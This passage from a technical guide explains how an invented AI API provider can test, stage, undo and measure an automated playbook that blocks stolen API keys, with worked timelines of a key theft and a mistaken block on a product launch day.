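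A suspended customer must also be able to reach the appeal form. Anthropic requires people to log in with the banned account to appeal, and lets banned users on its individual plans log in to export their data. Both work only if the ban leaves the login intact. During Cloudflare's November outage, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their control panel, because the login page used a Cloudflare challenge that had also failed. The invented company should accept appeals through a channel that doesn't depend on the key, address or firewall it used to block the customer.

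Customers can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic promised to notify users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. Hiding restrictions may make it harder for an attacker to learn what triggers them. But a lawyer who doesn't know that a weaker model is answering may rely on a poor contract summary, which can do more harm than an error message.

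The company can often warn customers before it cuts them off. If it suspects an account of slowly copying the model, for example, it could lower the account's rate limit and give the customer 24 hours to explain the traffic. A hospital that was only testing a new records system would then have a day of slower service instead of an outage.

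## Testing the response, undoing it and measuring the results

A wrong block does the least harm if the invented company finds it before the playbook can act on real customers. The company can replay old logs, run the rule so that it counts matches without blocking, and attack itself with a test key. It can then release the playbook to a few accounts before widening the release.

### Replaying old logs

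A replay runs a new rule over stored logs to see what it would have flagged. Elastic's *Validate and test rules* recommends previewing a rule on 7 to 14 days of normal activity and checking that known attacks appear in the results. Datadog's *Historical Jobs* describes a similar one-time search of stored logs. The company should also replay logs from an earlier theft and an earlier product launch, since two normal weeks may include neither.

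Previewing a rule in Elastic creates no alerts, but manually running an enabled rule over a past period does, and it also triggers any actions attached to the rule. If the playbook is one of those actions, it could block an address now because of requests sent days ago. Elastic advises pausing the actions first or testing in a separate workspace.

A replay can make a rule look better than it is. The stored logs are complete, whereas a live rule would have missed entries that arrived late. A list of hostile addresses may include the thief's address only because someone reported the theft afterwards. *Diviner* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates faults in large computing infrastructure. Its replays avoid this problem by using saved copies of the answers the system's tools gave at the time. Even then, a replay can't reproduce live permission checks, throttling or the timing between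 systems. It also can't show how customers' software would react to a refusal, so it would miss a retry storm.

An automated responder can replay traffic during an attack to test its response. An older feature of Shield Advanced, an AWS service that protects against floods of traffic, evaluates each new rule and deploys it only if it matches the attack and no other traffic.

### Counting without blocking

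A rule in count-only mode runs on live traffic and records its matches but blocks nothing. AWS's firewall offers this setting for each rule. AWS suggests collecting one to two weeks of production logs this way and advises against relying on logs from a test environment alone.

AWS explains that count mode usually reports more matches than there would be in production, because a counted request continues to later rules that may also match it. A counting rule also still attaches its labels to requests, so if another rule blocks requests with that label, customers can lose service during a trial meant to be harmless.

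Amazon GuardDuty gained a similar mode in September 2026. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty adds optional threat detection rules* (2026) announces 35 ready-made rules for activity that is suspicious in some accounts and routine in others, such as signing in without a second factor. In a dry run, GuardDuty counts each rule's matches but creates no findings, so customers can measure how often a rule matches before it can trigger an automated response (AWS's *How Custom Detection Rules work*). The rules use only CloudTrail management events. They could help the invented company detect misuse of its cloud credential, but they can't be used to test the company's own rule for customers' keys, because that rule uses the gateway's log.

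A dry run ends after 14 days, and GuardDuty then stops evaluating the rule, according to AWS's *Managing Custom Detection Rules*. A stopped rule produces no count, and neither does an active rule that never matches, so an empty chart on day 20 could mean that the rule was off or that nothing suspicious happened. The company can check by triggering the rule deliberately, for example by signing in to a test account without a second factor.

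Even a long trial may show little about how well rules work. Classmethod's *Reviewing the Results of Running AWS WAF Anti-DDoS Managed Rules on CloudFront* reports that AWS's anti-flood rules ran in count mode for 13 months without matching any requests. This suggests that the rules don't match that site's ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show that they would detect an attack.

The playbook needs its own dry run. Splunk's *Manage settings for a playbook*, part of its SOAR manual, describes a Safe Mode that allows only actions that read data. Safe Mode doesn't cover other playbooks that the first one calls, so those could still change the firewall. A playbook also loses the setting when someone exports it. Palo Alto Networks lets testers skip individual steps, such as blocking a user, and supply the output that the next step needs.

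### What 300 clean trials prove

No customer complains about a dry run, so an analyst has to check each proposed action. Suppose the playbook proposes ten a day for 30 days. Checking all 300 at five minutes each takes 25 hours, and the analyst finds no wrong ones. If the true share of wrong actions is *p* and the actions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The company can find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence by setting that chance to 5%:

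*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%*

At ten actions a day, a 1% error rate would mean about 37 wrong actions a year. They would cost about $1,800 if the playbook only lowers limits, but $73,000 if it suspends keys.

If no errors occur, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing a rate below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 clean trials, or 300 days at 10 trials a day. A single error in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The calculation fails if many trials have the same cause. If 200 of the 300 trials came from one attack on one afternoon, they count as closer to one trial than to 200.

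### Attacking with a test key

The dry run may not include any thefts, so the company has to stage one. It can create a fictitious customer and use that customer's key to send 300 requests a minute from outside its network. With the thief's 8,000-token requests, a six-minute test costs $72. Requests of 20 tokens would cost only 18 cents and still trigger the rule that counts requests, but they wouldn't test the token limits.

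AWS's GuardDuty tester covers more than 105 threat scenarios, but these involve AWS's own services, so the company has to write the test for its gateway. Dehghantanha suggests regular drills with safe incidents, such as a prompt that causes an endless loop, to time how quickly automated controls stop them.

The test should also check for unintended changes. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes 96 functional and integration tests of an automated responder and 30 measurements of its speed. In another test, the researchers queued 100 events at once, and the system passed only if it completed them all without creating duplicate incidents or unintended firewall rules.

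Even a correct block can have side effects. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders on a practice network. Blocking a machine also stopped its monitoring program from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer tell what was happening there. The invented company should check that logs still arrive after each block.

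### Releasing the playbook in stages

The playbook can then act on 1% of accounts, or 50 customers. If it would act ten times a day across all accounts, it will act on this group about once every ten days. That is too rare to measure its error rate, but even a few actions can reveal basic faults, such as a limit that never returns to normal. The company can then expand the group to 10% of accounts, where the playbook will act about once a day, and inspect about 14 actions over two weeks before including everyone.

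For one of its systems, Cloudflare releases changes to free customers first and moves more slowly with the most critical groups. The invented company should likewise release changes to hospitals last. The first group should still include a few willing customers with coding agents, because the playbook is most likely to handle their traffic incorrectly.

AWS recommends switching firewall rules one at a time from counting matching requests to blocking them, starting with the rule that has the fewest matches and the lowest risk of false positives. Staff watch the blocked requests for 24 to 72 hours before moving to the next rule, and return the rule to counting if it blocks legitimate traffic. Ten rules would take 10 to 30 days. AWS also recommends monitoring for at least two weeks after the last switch.

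### Undoing a change

Staff need a saved earlier version of every rule and playbook. Splunk lets users return to past revisions of a playbook, and AWS lets customers go back to an earlier version of some ready-made rule groups. But restoring an earlier version doesn't reverse what the newer one has already done.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up job that should have removed only the customer address ranges awaiting deletion. The job sent its filter without a value, which the server treated as a request for every range. It withdrew about 1,100 ranges, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Full recovery took over four more hours, partly because the job had also deleted the settings for about 300 ranges. Tests had covered the steps a customer would take, but not the job acting on its own.

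The invented company's *update_firewall* function could fail in a similar way. If a database error made the table of blocks look empty, the function would remove every block. It should stop and alert someone if it can't read the table, or if one run would remove more than ten addresses.

Restoring yesterday's settings would also release attackers whom the playbook had correctly blocked since then. The company can use its record of past actions to reverse only the faulty ones:

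```
to undo what playbook version 14 did since 09:00:
    turn on the halt switch
    for each change it made since 09:00, newest first:
        if an analyst has confirmed the attack: keep the change
        else if the setting still has version 14's value:
            restore the value it had before
        else: ask an analyst
```

The halt switch is a single setting that stops every playbook from making changes. Each playbook should check it immediately before every change, since one that checks only at the start could still block a customer after the switch is turned on. If a playbook can't read the setting, it should make no changes.

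The halt switch needs two levels. The first stops new restrictions but lets existing ones expire, because otherwise a halt could make a mistaken one-hour block permanent. The second stops everything, including clean-up jobs. Staff should test both levels with every type of action, because an untried use of a kill switch caused Cloudflare's December 2025 outage. According to Cloudflare, automated alerts came three minutes into that outage, but staff took another 21 minutes to reverse the change. When a playbook is still causing harm, staff can use the halt switch before they know the cause, which would save some of that time.

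Staff also need access that doesn't depend on the system they are repairing. Cloudflare secures its internal tools with its own products, so an outage can lock out the people who have to fix it. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. The invented company could keep an emergency login to its cloud provider's console that bypasses its own firewall and login page. The login should require a physical security key and alert the security team whenever anyone uses it.

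### Measures and how they can mislead

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time of the alert − time of the first hostile request |
| Time to contain | Time when hostile requests stop working − time of the first one |
| Precision | Alerts about real attacks ÷ all alerts |
| Wrong blocks per thousand users | 1,000 × users wrongly blocked in a month ÷ active users |
| Time to lift a wrong block | Time when service returns − time when the block began |
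| Money lost before containment | Total cost of hostile requests until they stop working |

The average detection time leaves out attacks that nobody finds, so a company that catches only the most obvious thefts can have a very short average. The recorded start time of an attack may also be too late until someone searches older logs for the thief's first test call.

Time to contain has the same weakness. Suppose the invented company stages 40 attacks twice. Its analysts contain 36 of them in a median of 28 minutes, and the playbook contains 15 in a median of nine minutes. The playbook's median is shorter, but it leaves out the 25 attacks the playbook failed to contain. After half an hour, the analysts have contained at least 18 attacks and the playbook at most 15. A better measure is the share of all known attacks contained within a fixed time.

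A model that acts early may also be acting without checking. Barnes treats a later first action as a sign of more investigation. GPT-5.2, which took a wrong action in 83% of incidents, first acted after about four of its 15 steps.

Precision can rise even when the system discards real attacks. In a simulation of a large provider's infrastructure, Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found that a language model removed 90% of the false positives passed to it, along with 31–44% of the attacks. If a model removed 90% of the invented company's 720 false alerts and 40% of its 11 true ones, precision would rise from 1.5% to about 8%, but analysts would miss about four of the thefts. The company should therefore also report the share of staged attacks it detects.

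Ten wrongly blocked accounts out of 5,000 is two per thousand, but one of them might belong to a law firm with 200 lawyers. The company should count the people affected where it can. It should also check a random sample of blocks that nobody complained about.

The median time to lift a wrong block may mostly reflect the expiry timer. If nine blocks expire after an hour and one lasts three days, the median is an hour. The company should also report the longest time, and measure each time from when the block begins, not from when the customer complains.

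Average losses can hide one very expensive theft. Nine thefts of $84 and one of $20,800 average about $2,160, which is far from any of the actual losses. Dehghantanha recommends reporting the worst case along with the expected loss over a fixed period. Neither figure includes the harm from exposed data.

*Diviner* reports about 52% less time from detection to mitigation in teams that used its AI investigator with specialist instructions, but notes that differences in staffing, incidents and available data may explain part of this. The invented company could get a fairer comparison by choosing the accounts for its staged release at random, apart from those it deliberately leaves until last.

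### The stolen key, minute by minute

This run uses the fastest loop through the SIEM, with that loop's longest delays. It leaves out the permanent token limit and the daily budget to test the playbook alone.

| Time | What happens | Thief's total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | The first request with customer 3,112's stolen key arrives, and the gateway accepts it | $0 |
| 14:33 | The thief has sent 300 requests | $12 |
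| 14:36 | The SIEM raises an alert for more than 100 requests in a minute | $48 |
| 14:37 | The playbook finds a new address range and a new client program, estimates a 90% probability of theft and lowers the limit to 10 requests a minute | $60 |
| 14:38 | The limit takes effect, and the playbook emails the customer and asks an analyst to approve suspension | $72 |
| 15:03 | The analyst finds prompts unrelated to the customer's work and phones the customer | $82 |
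| 15:08 | The customer doesn't recognise the address, and the analyst suspends the key | $84 |
| 15:10 | A search of the gateway's log confirms that the old key no longer works | $84 |
| 15:20 | The company sends a new key to the contact it had on file before the theft | $84 |
| 15:25 | The customer's software works again | $84 |

The time to detect is four minutes. The time to contain is six minutes if containment means stopping the heavy spending, but 36 minutes if it means ending the thief's access. In the 30 minutes between, the thief could still send 300 requests, enough to read stored contracts. The company has to choose one definition and use it consistently.

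A correct response also harms the customer. Its software sends about four requests a minute, which now compete with the thief's 300 for the ten allowed. Only about 3% of its requests get through, so the customer is practically offline for 47 minutes. A separate allowance for requests from its usual addresses would keep it working until the suspension at 15:08.

### The same playbook on a launch day

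Two weeks later, customer 1,840 launches a product that uses the invented company's API. Every minute, the product sends 120 requests of 1,500 tokens each, from new servers and with a new client program.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The product goes on sale |
| 09:04 | The SIEM raises the same alert |
| 09:05 | The playbook finds the same three signals, again estimates 90% and lowers the limit |
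| 09:06 | The gateway starts refusing 110 of every 120 requests, and the playbook emails the customer |
| 09:12 | The customer phones and quotes the reference number in the email |
| 09:20 | The analyst confirms that the servers belong to the customer |
| 09:22 | The analyst restores the old limit |
| 09:23 | Full service returns |

The wrong restriction lasts 17 minutes and causes about 1,870 refusals. Without the email and phone call, it could last half an hour and cause 3,300.

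The playbook used the wrong costs for this launch. It put the harm from wrongly lowering a limit at $50, but on a launch day the harm may be closer to the $2,000 figure for a suspension. It also used the thief's rate of $12 a minute, although this key was costing only 90 cents a minute. With both figures corrected, the cost rule would have required about 99% certainty before acting, and the playbook would only have alerted an analyst. The company should add the logs from this launch to those it replays before every later change.

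### Readiness checklist

The playbook is ready to act on all 5,000 accounts if the company can answer yes to each question:

- Did it stop every staged theft and leave a staged product launch alone?
- Have analysts checked at least 300 proposed actions, and could the company accept 1% of them being wrong?
- Have staff watched a restriction expire and the customer's service return?
- Does each type of action have its own hourly cap?
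- Have staff used both levels of the halt switch in the past three months?
- Can staff lift a block when their own office is blocked?
- Can a blocked customer reach a person without using the blocked key or address?
- Does a named person review wrong blocks every week, with the authority to turn the playbook off?
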